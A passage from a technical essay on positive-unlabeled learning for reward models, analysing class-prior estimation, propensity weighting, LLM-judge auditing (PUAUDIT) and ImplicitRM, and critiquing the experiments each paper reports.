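*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that irreducibility is hard to check because doing so requires the distribution of wrong outputs, which the developer doesn't have. A checker that favors some correct answers also causes an error that irreducibility doesn't prevent. The developer has to use the confirmed outputs in place of f₊, so the smallest ratio becomes P(s = 1) divided by the largest value of g(x).

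In the running example, the true value of π is 0.50. A reward model that uses only the form of an answer has a largest g of 0.45, so the estimate of π is 0.31/0.45 = 0.69, which is too high because there is no anchor set. A better reward model that can identify some standard answers as certainly correct does have an anchor set, but its largest g is 0.90, so the estimate drops to 0.31/0.90 = 0.34. This is too low because the checker confirms the anchors unusually often, and the method applies the checker's recall on them to all correct answers.

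The developer could instead pay experts to grade a random sample of outputs. A hundred grades would usually be enough to estimate π to within ten percentage points. The sample would also contain some outputs verified as wrong, so this would no longer strictly be PU learning. The estimate would go out of date as well, because training the policy changes π.

### Comparing the methods without cheating

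Papers on PU learning usually report that their own method is the best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared seventeen algorithms under the same conditions on two image datasets and two smaller datasets. None was best in every case, and some early, simple methods did well. After a correction for the sampling scheme, the non-negative risk method from 2017 came within about 2.5 percentage points of the best accuracy on all four image tasks.

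Many earlier papers had tuned their methods on validation data with labeled negatives, which aren't available in a real PU problem. Wang and colleagues tested two substitutes. *Proxy accuracy* follows from the same algebra as the unbiased risk. Up to a constant, accuracy equals 2π times the share of correct outputs that the model accepts, plus the share of all outputs that it rejects. If SCAR holds, the first share can be estimated from the confirmed outputs. *Proxy AUC* is the chance that a random confirmed output scores higher than a random unlabeled one. It doesn't require π, and under SCAR it ranks models in the same expected order as the true AUC, the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one.

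Proxy AUC suits a reward model that only has to rank outputs, because it doesn't help set the cutoff between right and wrong. For one algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the model with the best proxy AUC had a true AUC of 92.9%, as good as the model chosen with the true labels, but its accuracy was 65.7% against 85.8%.

Neither proxy shows when SCAR fails. In the running example, a scorer that ignores correctness and only ranks standard answers above unusual ones has a true AUC of 0.50 but a proxy AUC of 0.70. A scorer that accurately gives every output 0.5 has a lower proxy AUC, 0.50. A validation set from the same checker therefore favors the bias that the developer would want to detect.

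Wang and colleagues also measured the cost of giving a case-control method only the unconfirmed part of a single pool. Accuracy fell as the number of labeled positives grew, although more labels ought to help. Some algebra explains this. If E_U runs over only the unconfirmed outputs, the score that minimizes the unbiased risk under SCAR is

p(x) · (1 − πc)/(1 − c · p(x))

instead of p(x). With π = 0.5 and c = 0.62, an output with a 70% chance of being correct gets 0.85. From about 76% upward the formula exceeds 1, and the loss pushes all such outputs toward a score of 1. The mistake can therefore damage even the ranking among the best outputs, which is the part that matters most for picking a winner.

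The fix is to put the confirmed outputs back into the unlabeled batch when computing E_U. The table gives accuracy on four image tasks for models selected by proxy accuracy.

| Task | Unbiased risk | Unbiased risk, fixed | Non-negative risk | Non-negative risk, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first task | 80.2% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second task | 66.2% | 77.2% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
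| ImageNette, first task | 71.1% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| ImageNette, second task | 60.4% | 72.6% | 69.8% | 74.4% |

Most of the newer methods improved with the fix, though Dist-PU got slightly worse on the second CIFAR-10 task. For anyone training on a checker's verdicts, this one-line change probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. In the benchmark's single-pool setting, every positive has the same chance of being labeled, so the results don't extend to a checker that is more likely to label some positives than others.

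### Reward models trained on demonstrations

Robotics researchers brought these losses into reward learning before language models became the main application. A popular method at the time, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a *discriminator* to distinguish an expert's behavior from the agent's and rewards the agent for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* points out that this labels everything the agent does as failure, including its successes. Once the agent performs well, the discriminator can distinguish its behavior from the expert's only by irrelevant details, such as background features.

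The paper treats the agent's behavior as unlabeled and trains the discriminator with the non-negative risk. In a task where a simulated robot arm lifts an object, the ordinary discriminator correctly classified fewer held-out expert demonstrations as training went on. The PU discriminator continued to classify all of them correctly, and the agent reached nearly expert performance.

The researchers tuned the class prior by hand. With a low value the discriminator leaned toward labeling everything a failure, with a high value it labeled everything a success, and 0.5 worked best. The researchers acknowledge that the true value should rise as the agent improves, and they leave a method for tracking it to future work.

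*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* also used a rate of 0.5, although only about a quarter of its robot episodes were successful. The PU loss still raised the average return from 173 to 214 on a sliding task and from 232 to 257 on a stacking task. Training with the true rewards gave 312 and 300, respectively. However, the demonstrations were a random sixteenth of the successful episodes, so SCAR held by construction.

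In a harder test from *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, the background objects in the demonstrations were shaped differently from those in the agent's environment. A discriminator could then separate expert from agent perfectly using the background objects alone. The PU versions still did better than the ordinary ones, and one stayed close to optimal.

The clamp is a plausible explanation. If the discriminator accepts all demonstrations and rejects all unlabeled behavior, the second part of the risk goes negative and the update reverses. This pushes the discriminator to classify some share of the unlabeled data as successful. The paper notes that the loss does not determine which examples these are, and that this depends on what the network can easily learn. Here, whether an object was lifted was evidently easier to learn than the shape of the background objects. With math answers, the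 easier criterion might be whether an output looks like a standard answer, and the same pressure would then lead the discriminator to credit the wrong outputs.

### Auditing language-model judges

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies PU learning to language models that judge which of two responses is better. Its method, PUAUDIT, is meant to find verdicts that a human would disagree with. The positives are comparisons that humans have reviewed, and the unlabeled examples have only the judge's verdict.

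PUAUDIT represents each comparison by subtracting the losing response's internal representation in a reward model from the winning response's. It then uses partial optimal transport to match the reviewed comparisons to the unlabeled ones whose differences point in the most similar directions. This method may leave a set share of the unlabeled comparisons unmatched. If an unlabeled comparison gets only a weak match, PUAUDIT reverses the judge's verdict.

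Zhang and colleagues motivate the method by saying that human review is selective and concentrates on fluent or high-impact outputs. But their theory assumes that the reviewed positives have the same distribution as all positives (SCAR). It also assumes that all positives lie within a cone around one direction and that negatives lie outside it by a margin, which is much stronger than irreducibility. Before matching, PUAUDIT discards the reviewed positives that are farthest from the rest of their question type. This removes noise but probably makes the reference set even less representative. PUAUDIT would be likely to reverse a correct verdict on an unusual kind of response, because the response would have few neighbors in that set.

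Agreement with humans rose on all six question types when the judge was Mistral-7B, a small open model. The largest gain was from 37.6% to 63.5%, but with ties excluded, reversing all the judge's original verdicts on that type would have given 62.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 6.9, and with a third judge, agreement on one question type fell by 11.9 points. These results come from random splits of human-annotated data, so they do not test the selective review that motivates the method.

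### What the corrected score becomes when SCAR fails

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) observes that labeled positives are often easier to obtain or more obviously positive. If a checker selects positives this way, the formulas above have a simple large-sample limit.

Consider the unbiased risk for outputs with features x, with E_U running over the whole pool. The confirmed outputs stand in for the correct ones, so outputs of this kind enter as correct with weight π · f_confirmed(x) and as wrong with weight f(x) − π · f_confirmed(x). With the logarithmic loss, the best score is the share of the weight that counts as correct, π · f_confirmed(x)/f(x). Since f_confirmed(x) = (e(x)/c) · f₊(x) and πf₊(x)/f(x) = p(x), the score is

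p̂(x) = p(x) · e(x)/c = g(x)/c.

Elkan and Noto's division gives the same result. Scores are too high for correct answers with above-average propensity and too low for those with below-average propensity. In the running example, standard answers get 0.45/0.62 = 0.73 and unusual ones get 0.10/0.62 = 0.16, although both should get 0.50.

The corrected score is the uncorrected score multiplied by 1/c, so the correction changes neither the ranking nor the group-normalized advantages, and an error in c or π doesn't affect them either. To change the ranking, a method has to replace c with an estimate of e(x). Propensity weighting does this, and ImplicitRM does it for reward models.

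The correction can even lose some of the ranking, because p(x) · e(x)/c can exceed 1. Any standard answer with more than a 69% chance of being correct has g(x) above 0.62. If the developer caps the scores at 1, all these answers tie. The unbiased risk has no minimum for them, so minimizing it keeps raising their scores.

Selective confirmation can still preserve the correct ranking. Bekker and Davis describe a case in which positives that look more like negatives are less likely to be labeled. The propensity e(x) then rises with p(x), so g(x) = e(x) · p(x) also rises with p(x) and keeps the outputs in the right order. A reviewer who approves only the clearest proofs might come close to this case if the clearest proofs are also the most likely to be right. The running example is different because the propensity depends on the form of the answer, which is unrelated to its correctness.

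In *When are time-to-event models a waste of time*, Weng and Engelhard (2026) confirmed the limit in simulations. They generated 4,000 artificial patients, some of whom had a disease that doctors might not diagnose before the study ended. In the baseline, half the patients had the disease, and half of those went undiagnosed. One pair of features determined who had the disease, and another pair influenced how soon they were diagnosed. The table gives the AUC for a plain logistic regression that counts undiagnosed patients as healthy, for the unbiased risk, and for a model trained on the true disease status.

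| Simulation | Undiagnosed counted as healthy | Unbiased risk | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of diagnosis unrelated to features | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Baseline | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Little variation in when follow-up ends | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| More patients undiagnosed | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

When diagnosis was unrelated to the features, the uncorrected model ranked the patients as well as the one with true labels, so its ranking needed no correction. When diagnosis depended on the features, the correction recovered at most a small part of the loss and in one case increased it. The rankings are not identical because the samples are finite and a logistic regression can't represent every g(x) exactly.

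### What the correction still changes

Rescaling matters when the scores are used for more than ranking. For example, a filter might keep every output scoring above 0.5, or a reward might combine correctness with a second term, such as a length penalty. With c at 0.62, uncorrected scores shrink the difference between a right and a wrong answer by 38%, which makes the length penalty relatively stronger. Group normalization doesn't undo this, because it happens after the two terms are added. Dividing each set of scores by its own rate also makes them comparable across subjects, for example when one checker has 90% recall on arithmetic and another has 30% on proofs.

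These benefits are less reliable when SCAR does not hold. In the running example, the corrected scores average 0.50 over the pool, which is the true share of correct outputs, but this is not evidence that the scores are accurate because the developer supplied 0.50 as the prior. A filter at 0.5 would have discarded every output before the correction. With the corrected scores, it keeps all 600 standard answers, half of which are wrong, and discards all 200 correct unusual answers.

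With finite data, the choice of loss can affect the ranking. A large reward model trained to count hidden positives as wrong may memorize which outputs the checker confirmed, and the non-negative risk discourages this. The robotics results suggest that using this risk can help substantially when there are few positives and the network is flexible.

The correction also adds noise, especially when recall is low. At recall c, each confirmed output has a weight of 1/c as a correct example and −(1 − c)/c as a wrong one. These weights are 1.61 and −0.61 at a recall of 62%, but 10 and −9 at a recall of 10%, so a few unusual confirmed outputs can then pull the reward model toward their peculiarities.

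## Modeling which correct answers get confirmed

Since a single rate cannot change the ranking, a developer who doubts SCAR needs a separate propensity for each kind of output. With the right propensities, the correction is short and exact, but they are hard to find because the checker's verdicts alone do not determine them.

### Weighting each confirmed output by its own propensity

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis extended the SCAR correction to varying propensities in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. If a checker confirms one in five correct outputs of some kind, each confirmed output represents five correct ones. The other four are unconfirmed, so the loss counts them as wrong. To correct for this, the loss counts the confirmed output as correct with a weight of 5 and as wrong with a weight of −4.

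In general, a confirmed output has weight 1/e(x) as correct and 1 − 1/e(x) as wrong, and an unconfirmed output has weight 1 as wrong. If ℓ(f, +) and ℓ(f, −) are again the losses of an output treated as correct and as wrong, the loss on one output is

s · [(1/e(x)) · ℓ(f, +) + (1 − 1/e(x)) · ℓ(f, −)] + (1 − s) · ℓ(f, −).

This is unbiased if the checker never confirms a wrong output. A wrong output then always has s = 0 and contributes ℓ(f, −), as it should. A correct output has s = 1 with probability e(x), so on average it contributes

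ℓ(f, +) + (e(x) − 1) · ℓ(f, −) + (1 − e(x)) · ℓ(f, −) = ℓ(f, +),

which is also what it should contribute. The table applies the weights to the running example.

| | Standard form | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Confirmed outputs | 270 | 40 |
| Weight of each as correct | 1.11 | 5 |
| Weight of each as wrong | −0.11 | −4 |
| Total weight as correct | 300 | 200 |
| Total weight as wrong | 330 − 30 = 300 | 360 − 160 = 200 |
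| Best score | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both kinds of answer now get the correct score, without the bias toward standard answers, but the correction adds noise. Over repeated batches of this size, the score for standard answers would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The score for unusual answers would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.08, because it is based on 40 confirmations that each count five times. The paper's bound on the error of the estimated loss understates this noise because it depends on the largest possible loss but leaves out the factor 1/e(x). At a propensity of 0.20, the bound should be up to five times as wide.

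### Answers that the checker never confirms

Weighting cannot help a kind of answer with e(x) = 0. The formula divides by zero there and, more importantly, there are no confirmed outputs of that kind to weight. If the running example's checker rejected every unusual answer, all 200 correct unusual answers would count as wrong, and their score would be 0 however the developer weighted the standard answers. Propensity methods therefore assume that every kind of correct output has some chance of being confirmed. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) call this the positivity condition in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*.

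Rule-based checkers often give some kinds of correct answers no chance of being confirmed. Two of the four configurations that Xin tested rejected every unreduced fraction. Describing outputs coarsely can hide such gaps. Suppose the 400 unusual answers consist of 80 oddly formatted decimals and 320 unreduced fractions, with half of each kind correct, and the checker confirms all 40 correct decimals and no fractions. The average propensity of unusual answers is still 0.20, so a developer who weights by form gives each confirmed decimal a weight of 5.

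If the reward model can tell decimals from fractions, the decimals then carry a total weight of 200 as correct and −120 as wrong. The loss pushes their score toward 1, although half of them are wrong, and the fractions score 0. Before the correction the decimals would have scored 0.50, so the weights have made the scores less accurate. The propensity model has to make every distinction that the reward model can learn and that affects the checker's verdicts. At that level of detail many propensities are exactly zero, and the answers with zero propensity can be recovered only with verdicts from another source.

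### Weights from estimated propensities

A developer usually has only an estimate ê(x). The learned score then approaches

g(x)/ê(x) = p(x) · e(x)/ê(x),

so the relative error in the propensity passes straight into the score. Errors are most costly where propensities are low. Estimating 0.80 instead of 0.90 for standard answers gives a score of 0.56 instead of 0.50. Estimating 0.10 instead of 0.20 for unusual ones gives a score of 1. Bekker and colleagues also show that only the propensities of correct outputs matter, since a wrong output never gets the chance to use its weight.

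Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, deal with the part of the error that all estimates share. They divide each weight by the sum over all confirmed outputs,

wᵢ = (1/êᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/êⱼ),

and put the weighted averages into the SCAR risk in place of the plain averages over confirmed outputs. If every estimate is half the true value, the factor of two cancels. The method needs the class prior π as an input. On a task that separates even from odd handwritten digits, with some digits far more likely to carry labels than others, the non-negative risk had an accuracy of 87.8%. Propensity weights raised it to 91.0%, and normalizing them raised it to 92.5%.

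PUe's way of estimating the propensities is less convincing. It trains a network to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones, and penalizes it if its predictions do not add up to the number of labeled examples. Such a network estimates g(x), which already adds up to that number, so the penalty does not push the estimate toward e(x). Because g(x) equals e(x) only where p(x) = 1, the method implicitly assumes that right and wrong outputs do not overlap.

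Where they do overlap, weighting by 1/g(x) gives the confirmed outputs the same distribution as the whole pool, and with enough data every output that could be confirmed gets the score π. This happens to be right in the running example, because both kinds of answer are correct half the time. If only a quarter of the unusual answers were correct, π would be 0.40, and PUe would score both kinds at 0.40 instead of 0.50 and 0.25.

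Image tasks suit the method because photographs of vehicles and animals hardly overlap. Wang, Chen and colleagues labeled 1,000 vehicle images from CIFAR-10 and varied how many came from each of four vehicle classes. The table shows accuracy with and without PUe for Dist-PU, a method that uses the class prior to stop a model from predicting too few positives.

| Shares of the four classes among labeled images | Dist-PU | Dist-PU with PUe |
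|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| 10%, 10%, 30%, 50% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 8%, 86%, 2%, 4% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| 72%, 15%, 10%, 3% | 84.5% | 87.0% |

In the worst case, uneven labeling lowered performance by 7.4 points, and PUe recovered 2.5 of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues observe that the gains weaken when selection is extreme, because some propensities are close to zero. A class with a 2% share has only 20 labeled images. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where nobody knows the true propensities, PUe added between 0.2 and 1.8 points to four methods, about as much as results varied between runs.

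### The verdicts fix only a product

Propensities are hard to estimate because the verdicts determine only the product g(x) = e(x) · p(x), so p(x) could be anywhere between g(x) and 1. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022) that infinitely many pairs of e(x) and p(x) explain the same data. One of these pairs sets every propensity to 1, which amounts to counting all unconfirmed outputs as wrong.

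Knowing the share of correct outputs does not solve this. The table gives four explanations of the running example, all of which have π = 0.50 and imply confirmation rates of 0.45 and 0.10.

| Explanation | p, standard | e, standard | p, unusual | e, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Equal propensities (SCAR) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Checker misses no standard answer | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
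| Checker misses no unusual answer | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Knowing π narrows the ranges. The chance that a standard answer is correct must lie between 0.45 and 0.77, whereas without π it could be as high as 1. For an unusual answer, the chance must lie between 0.10 and 0.58. But standard answers are better under some of the four explanations and unusual answers are better under others, and a reward model has to determine which are better. Further verdicts from the same checker cannot show which explanation is right, because all four assign the same probability to every verdict. If an algorithm returns a single explanation, that choice came from an assumption, the algorithm's starting point or the structure of its networks.

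Rough knowledge of the checker gives rough bounds on how often answers are correct. If the developer is sure that every propensity lies between 0.20 and 0.95, then standard answers are correct at least 47% of the time and unusual ones at most 50%. These ranges overlap slightly. Raising the lower limit on the propensity to 0.22, for instance, would be enough to conclude that standard answers are more often correct. That conclusion would be false in the running example, where the true propensity of unusual answers is 0.20, so the bounds are only as reliable as the limits used to compute them.

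The propensity function can be fully identified, but only under stronger assumptions than those that identify π under SCAR. Gerych and colleagues prove that neither irreducibility nor a region where all outputs are correct is enough to determine a general propensity function. The assumptions must also restrict the propensities themselves or rule out overlap between correct and incorrect outputs.

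### When the checker looks at fewer features than the reward model

Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features that predict correctness. The developer can then sort the outputs into groups in which the propensity is constant. SCAR holds within each group, so the SCAR methods apply there, though they still require an anchor set or something similar.

In the running example, the groups are the two forms of answer. Suppose the reward model also takes the reasoning as input and can identify some answers of each form as certainly correct. The confirmation rates of these answers, 0.90 for standard ones and 0.20 for unusual ones, are the two propensities. But if the most reliable unusual answers the model can identify are only 80% likely to be correct, their confirmation rate is 0.16. The developer then mistakes 0.16 for the propensity, and the scores of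 all unusual answers are 25% too high.

This assumption is quite plausible for a rule-based math checker, which compares only the final answer with the reference. Among correct answers, the quality of the reasoning should therefore not affect the verdict. The assumption is much less plausible for a reviewer or a language-model judge, because clear writing can make a proof both more likely to be right and easier to approve.

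*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) adds that confirmation cannot be modeled if it depends on something the data do not record. A math checker's confirmations may depend on the form of its reference answer, but this need not prevent modeling, because the developer has the reference and can give it to the propensity model even though the reward model will never see it.

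Features that change confirmation without changing correctness can show how the propensity varies, but not its level. Suppose a developer assigns long proofs to reviewers at random. Reviewers with one hour per proof approve 10%, and those with three hours approve 40%. The extra time makes the propensity four times as high, but its level remains unknown. The developer does learn that at least 40% of the proofs are correct, while the one-hour reviews alone would have shown only that at least 10% are.

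To avoid fitting a separate model to each group, Bekker and colleagues train one classifier and one propensity model together in an algorithm called SAR-EM. Given current estimates p̂ and ê, the probability that an unconfirmed output is correct is

p̂(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê).

The algorithm uses these probabilities as provisional labels, retrains both models and repeats. When it trains the propensity model, it weights each output by its probability of being correct, because propensities apply only to correct outputs.

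SAR-EM was tested on eight datasets with added artificial yes-or-no features. These features determined the propensities, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and the algorithm was told which features they were. SAR-EM ranked positives above negatives significantly better than two SCAR methods and a model that treated unlabeled examples as negative. That last model sometimes beat the SCAR methods.

On all but one dataset, the mean squared error of the propensities was below 0.1, which the paper calls very accurate. But guessing 0.5 for every example would give an error of at most 0.09, so an error just below 0.1 is weak evidence of accuracy. The many errors close to zero are better evidence, and they show that the method can work when the developer knows which features drive selection. A developer who has read the checker's code may well know them.

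Jain, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Class Prior Estimation with Biased Positives and Unlabeled Examples*, estimate π when labeling favors some regions of the positive class. According to Gerych and colleagues, this method assumes that positives form clusters, each with a constant propensity, which would also make it possible to recover those propensities. The running example fits this pattern, with one cluster for each form of answer.

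### Assuming a formula for both factors

*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* assumes that correctness p(x) and propensity e(x) each follow a logistic curve, which maps a weighted sum of the features to a probability between 0 and 1. The paper proves that the product p(x)e(x) then determines the two curves, but not which one is correctness and which is propensity, because swapping them gives the same product and therefore the same likelihood.

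To break the tie, the paper requires correctness to have larger coefficients than confirmation, measured by the sum of their absolute values. Roughly, correctness must depend more strongly on the features than confirmation does. In the running example, form strongly affects confirmation but has no effect on correctness, so the rule picks the mirror image instead of the true explanation. In the mirror image, standard answers are correct 90% of the time and unusual ones 20% of the time, and the checker confirms half of the correct answers of each kind. Knowing π would expose this particular mistake, because the mirror image implies that π is 0.62, while its true value is 0.50.

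A logistic curve is also an odd way to model a rule-based checker. A rule that rejects every unreduced fraction makes the propensity drop abruptly to zero, but a smooth curve fitted to it will give those fractions a small positive propensity.

### Assuming that better answers are easier to confirm

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019) learn a score that ranks outputs in the same order as p(x), then choose a threshold. Kumagai and colleagues explain that the method assumes g(x) and p(x) rank outputs the same way. Under that assumption, predictions of confirmation are already in the right order, as with the reviewer who approves only the clearest proofs. The assumption therefore helps a developer who needs a cutoff between right and wrong outputs, but adds nothing for one who needs a ranking.

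The *probabilistic gap* assumption is more specific. The gap is p(x) − (1 − p(x)), the margin by which an output is more likely to be right than wrong, and positives with a small gap are less likely to get a label. Gerych and colleagues use a version in which the propensity is proportional to correctness, e(x) = k · p(x), and some outputs are certainly correct. Then g(x) = k · p(x)², which gives

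p(x) = √(g(x)/k).

With k = 0.90, the running example's answers get 0.71 and 0.33. The square root shrinks the bias but keeps the order of g(x), so standard answers still rank first. On all eight datasets in Kumagai and colleagues' experiments, this method had the same AUC, to four decimal places, as a classifier that counts unlabeled examples as negative. We would expect this if one score is an increasing function of the other.

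*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general assumption about labeling and avoids estimating propensities. Calibrating a threshold also does not change the underlying ranking.

### Assuming that the features settle correctness

Gerych and colleagues also consider the case where the features determine whether an example is positive, which they call *local certainty*. Every correct output then has p(x) = 1, so its propensity is g(x), and any output with a nonzero chance of confirmation must be correct. The propensity can be any function of the features as long as it is positive.

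Mathematics satisfies this in principle, but a reward model works with imperfect features. A model given only the form of an answer would classify all 1,000 outputs in the running example as correct, because both forms are sometimes confirmed. Even a much better model rarely predicts a confirmation probability of exactly zero. It would have to separate hidden positives with a tiny propensity from wrong outputs, which are never confirmed, and the two groups look almost the same in the data.

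### Using information from outside the verdicts

Kumagai and colleagues assume that each labeled positive comes with a *confidence* r(x), the probability that an example with its features is positive. Dividing g(x) by the confidence gives the propensity, e(x) = g(x)/r(x), and each labeled example is weighted by the inverse, r(x)/g(x). In the running example, a confidence of 0.50 gives weights of 1.11 and 5, the same as before. The confidences need not be accurate probabilities, because Kumagai and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of them leads to the same best ranking.

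Kumagai and colleagues tested this with 5,000 training examples per dataset, of which 5% to 20% were positive, and labeled a biased sample of one tenth of the positives. On CIFAR-10, the method's average AUC was 0.864 with confidences and 0.837 with every confidence set to 1, compared with 0.801 for a classifier that treated unlabeled examples as negative. On a diabetes dataset, that classifier did as well as the full method. The confidences came from another classifier trained on 10,000 fully labeled examples. The researchers used those labels only to create a controlled test, but a developer who had them would have little need for the method.

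The confidence that the formula needs for a checker's output is also easy to misunderstand. It is the share of correct answers among all outputs with the same features, including those that nobody confirmed. An expert who looks at a confirmed answer will instead report how sure they are that this answer is correct, which will be near 1. When human annotators of CIFAR-10 images supplied the confidences, the average was close to 1, and the method did no better than with every confidence set to 1 (AUC 0.599 against 0.600).

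Records of how the labels were produced are more practical. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only positive results. The propensity is then the chance of testing a patient times the chance of storing the result. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) similarly treats an observed positive as the combined result of exposure to a user and the user's label, and uses data on exposure.

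A team that logs which outputs its reviewers opened is in the same position. If the team chooses those outputs at random, it knows the first factor exactly. It still doesn't know the second, the chance that a reviewer approves a correct output after opening it, and this is the factor that depends on how easy the output is to follow.

### ImplicitRM, a reward model with its own propensity model

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) bring propensities into reward models for language models. Their method, ImplicitRM, learns from user actions such as copying a response. Copying a response counts as confirming it, and a response that satisfies the user but isn't copied is a hidden positive. They note that people often copy answers to factual questions but rarely copy chat replies, even good ones.

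The method divides responses into four groups by whether the user is satisfied and whether the user is inclined to act. A copy is recorded only if both are true. Let p̂ be the estimated chance of satisfaction and ê the estimated chance of acting. The table gives the probability that an uncopied response belongs to each of the other three groups, leaving out a small smoothing constant.

| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to act | Probability if there was no copy |
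|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Negative-active | No | Yes | (1 − p̂)ê / (1 − p̂ê) |
| Positive-passive | Yes | No | p̂(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê) |
| Negative-passive | No | No | (1 − p̂)(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê) |

Two small networks on top of the same frozen language model produce p̂ and ê. The preference network, which becomes the reward model, trains with the combined probability of the two positive groups as its label. The propensity network uses the combined probability of the two active groups. The method then recomputes the groups and repeats. SAR-EM uses the same positive-passive formula for hidden positives, so the two algorithms are closely related. But SAR-EM explicitly lists the features that may affect the propensity, while ImplicitRM gives both networks all features.

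Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. The proof is sound, but the condition is largely circular. Computing the correct probability that an uncopied response is positive-passive requires the true p(x) and e(x), and the reward model is supposed to learn p(x).

Without that condition, training has no reason to prefer the truth. Take any pair of estimates whose product is g(x). Averaged over copied and uncopied responses, the preference network's label is

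g + (1 − g) · p̂(1 − ê)/(1 − p̂ê) = g + p̂ − p̂ê = p̂.

The label equals the network's current prediction, so training doesn't change the network, and the same is true of the propensity network. This holds at all four explanations of the running example, so training that starts at any of them stays there.

The two networks are also interchangeable. Swapping p̂ and ê leaves the likelihood unchanged and turns each network's loss into the other's. Both have the same architecture and inputs, so only their random starting weights and the details of training distinguish the reward model from the propensity model. If both started with identical predictions, they would remain identical and settle at √g(x), which is 0.67 for standard answers and 0.32 for unusual ones. The reward model would then again rank answers as a model that counts unconfirmed outputs as wrong does.

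### What the ImplicitRM experiments tested

Wang, Yang and colleagues simulated user feedback on three datasets with known ratings: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). They split each dataset's ratings at the median into good and bad. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the scores explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
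|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied counted as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unbiased risk | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Non-negative risk | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM has the highest R² on all three, although SelectMix has a lower mean absolute error on the first two. Whether this is evidence about selective confirmation depends on how the simulation chose which good responses got a copy. According to the paper's appendix, the probability of acting is 0.5^(1 − y), where y is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, so every good response has a probability of 1 and every bad one 0.5. A second step hides copies at random until a chosen share of the good responses remains visible.

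So all good responses have the same propensity, which means the simulation satisfies SCAR and does not contain the problem that ImplicitRM was built to solve. Bad responses have a different propensity, but this does not affect the data because a bad response never produces a recorded copy.

This also changes the meaning of the low scores in the first row. Under SCAR, counting uncopied responses as bad shrinks the scores without changing their ranking, but R² penalizes the shrinkage. If half the responses are good, halving a perfect model's scores lowers its R² from 1 to 0.5. The gap on UltraFeedback fits this explanation, since it is about 0.65 when a tenth of the good responses get a copy and 0.10 when nine tenths do. The paper reports no measure of ranking, so the table can't show how much of the improvement would remain for a policy trained with GRPO.

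The non-negative risk also corrects the scale, so it is the fairer comparison. ImplicitRM leads it by 0.03 on HelpSteer, 0.05 on UltraFeedback and 0.14 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Something other than selection bias must explain these leads, and the ablations suggest that differences in training could be part of it. One variant of ImplicitRM sets the positive-passive probability to zero, so that no uncopied response counts as good. Its preference loss is then identical to the loss of the uncorrected method in the first row, so the two should score about the same.

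They do not. The other variant freezes the propensity network. On HelpSteer, the two variants scored 0.24 and 0.22, and the uncorrected method scored 0.12. The paper's text and table disagree about which variant got which score, but either way, two models with the same loss differ by at least 0.10, three times ImplicitRM's lead over the non-negative risk on that dataset.

Wang, Yang and colleagues take the poor result with a frozen propensity network as evidence that propensities vary between responses. But in their simulation, all good responses have the same propensity. The frozen network is untrained, so it supplies wrong values, which distort the scores whether or not the true propensity is constant.

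The downstream experiment is more relevant in one respect, because GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two policies for 20 steps with reward models learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, and a language model judged whether their responses to harmful requests were safe. The table shows the share of safe responses for Qwen2.5-7B on three safety benchmarks.

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
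|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied counted as bad | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| SelectMix | 90.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

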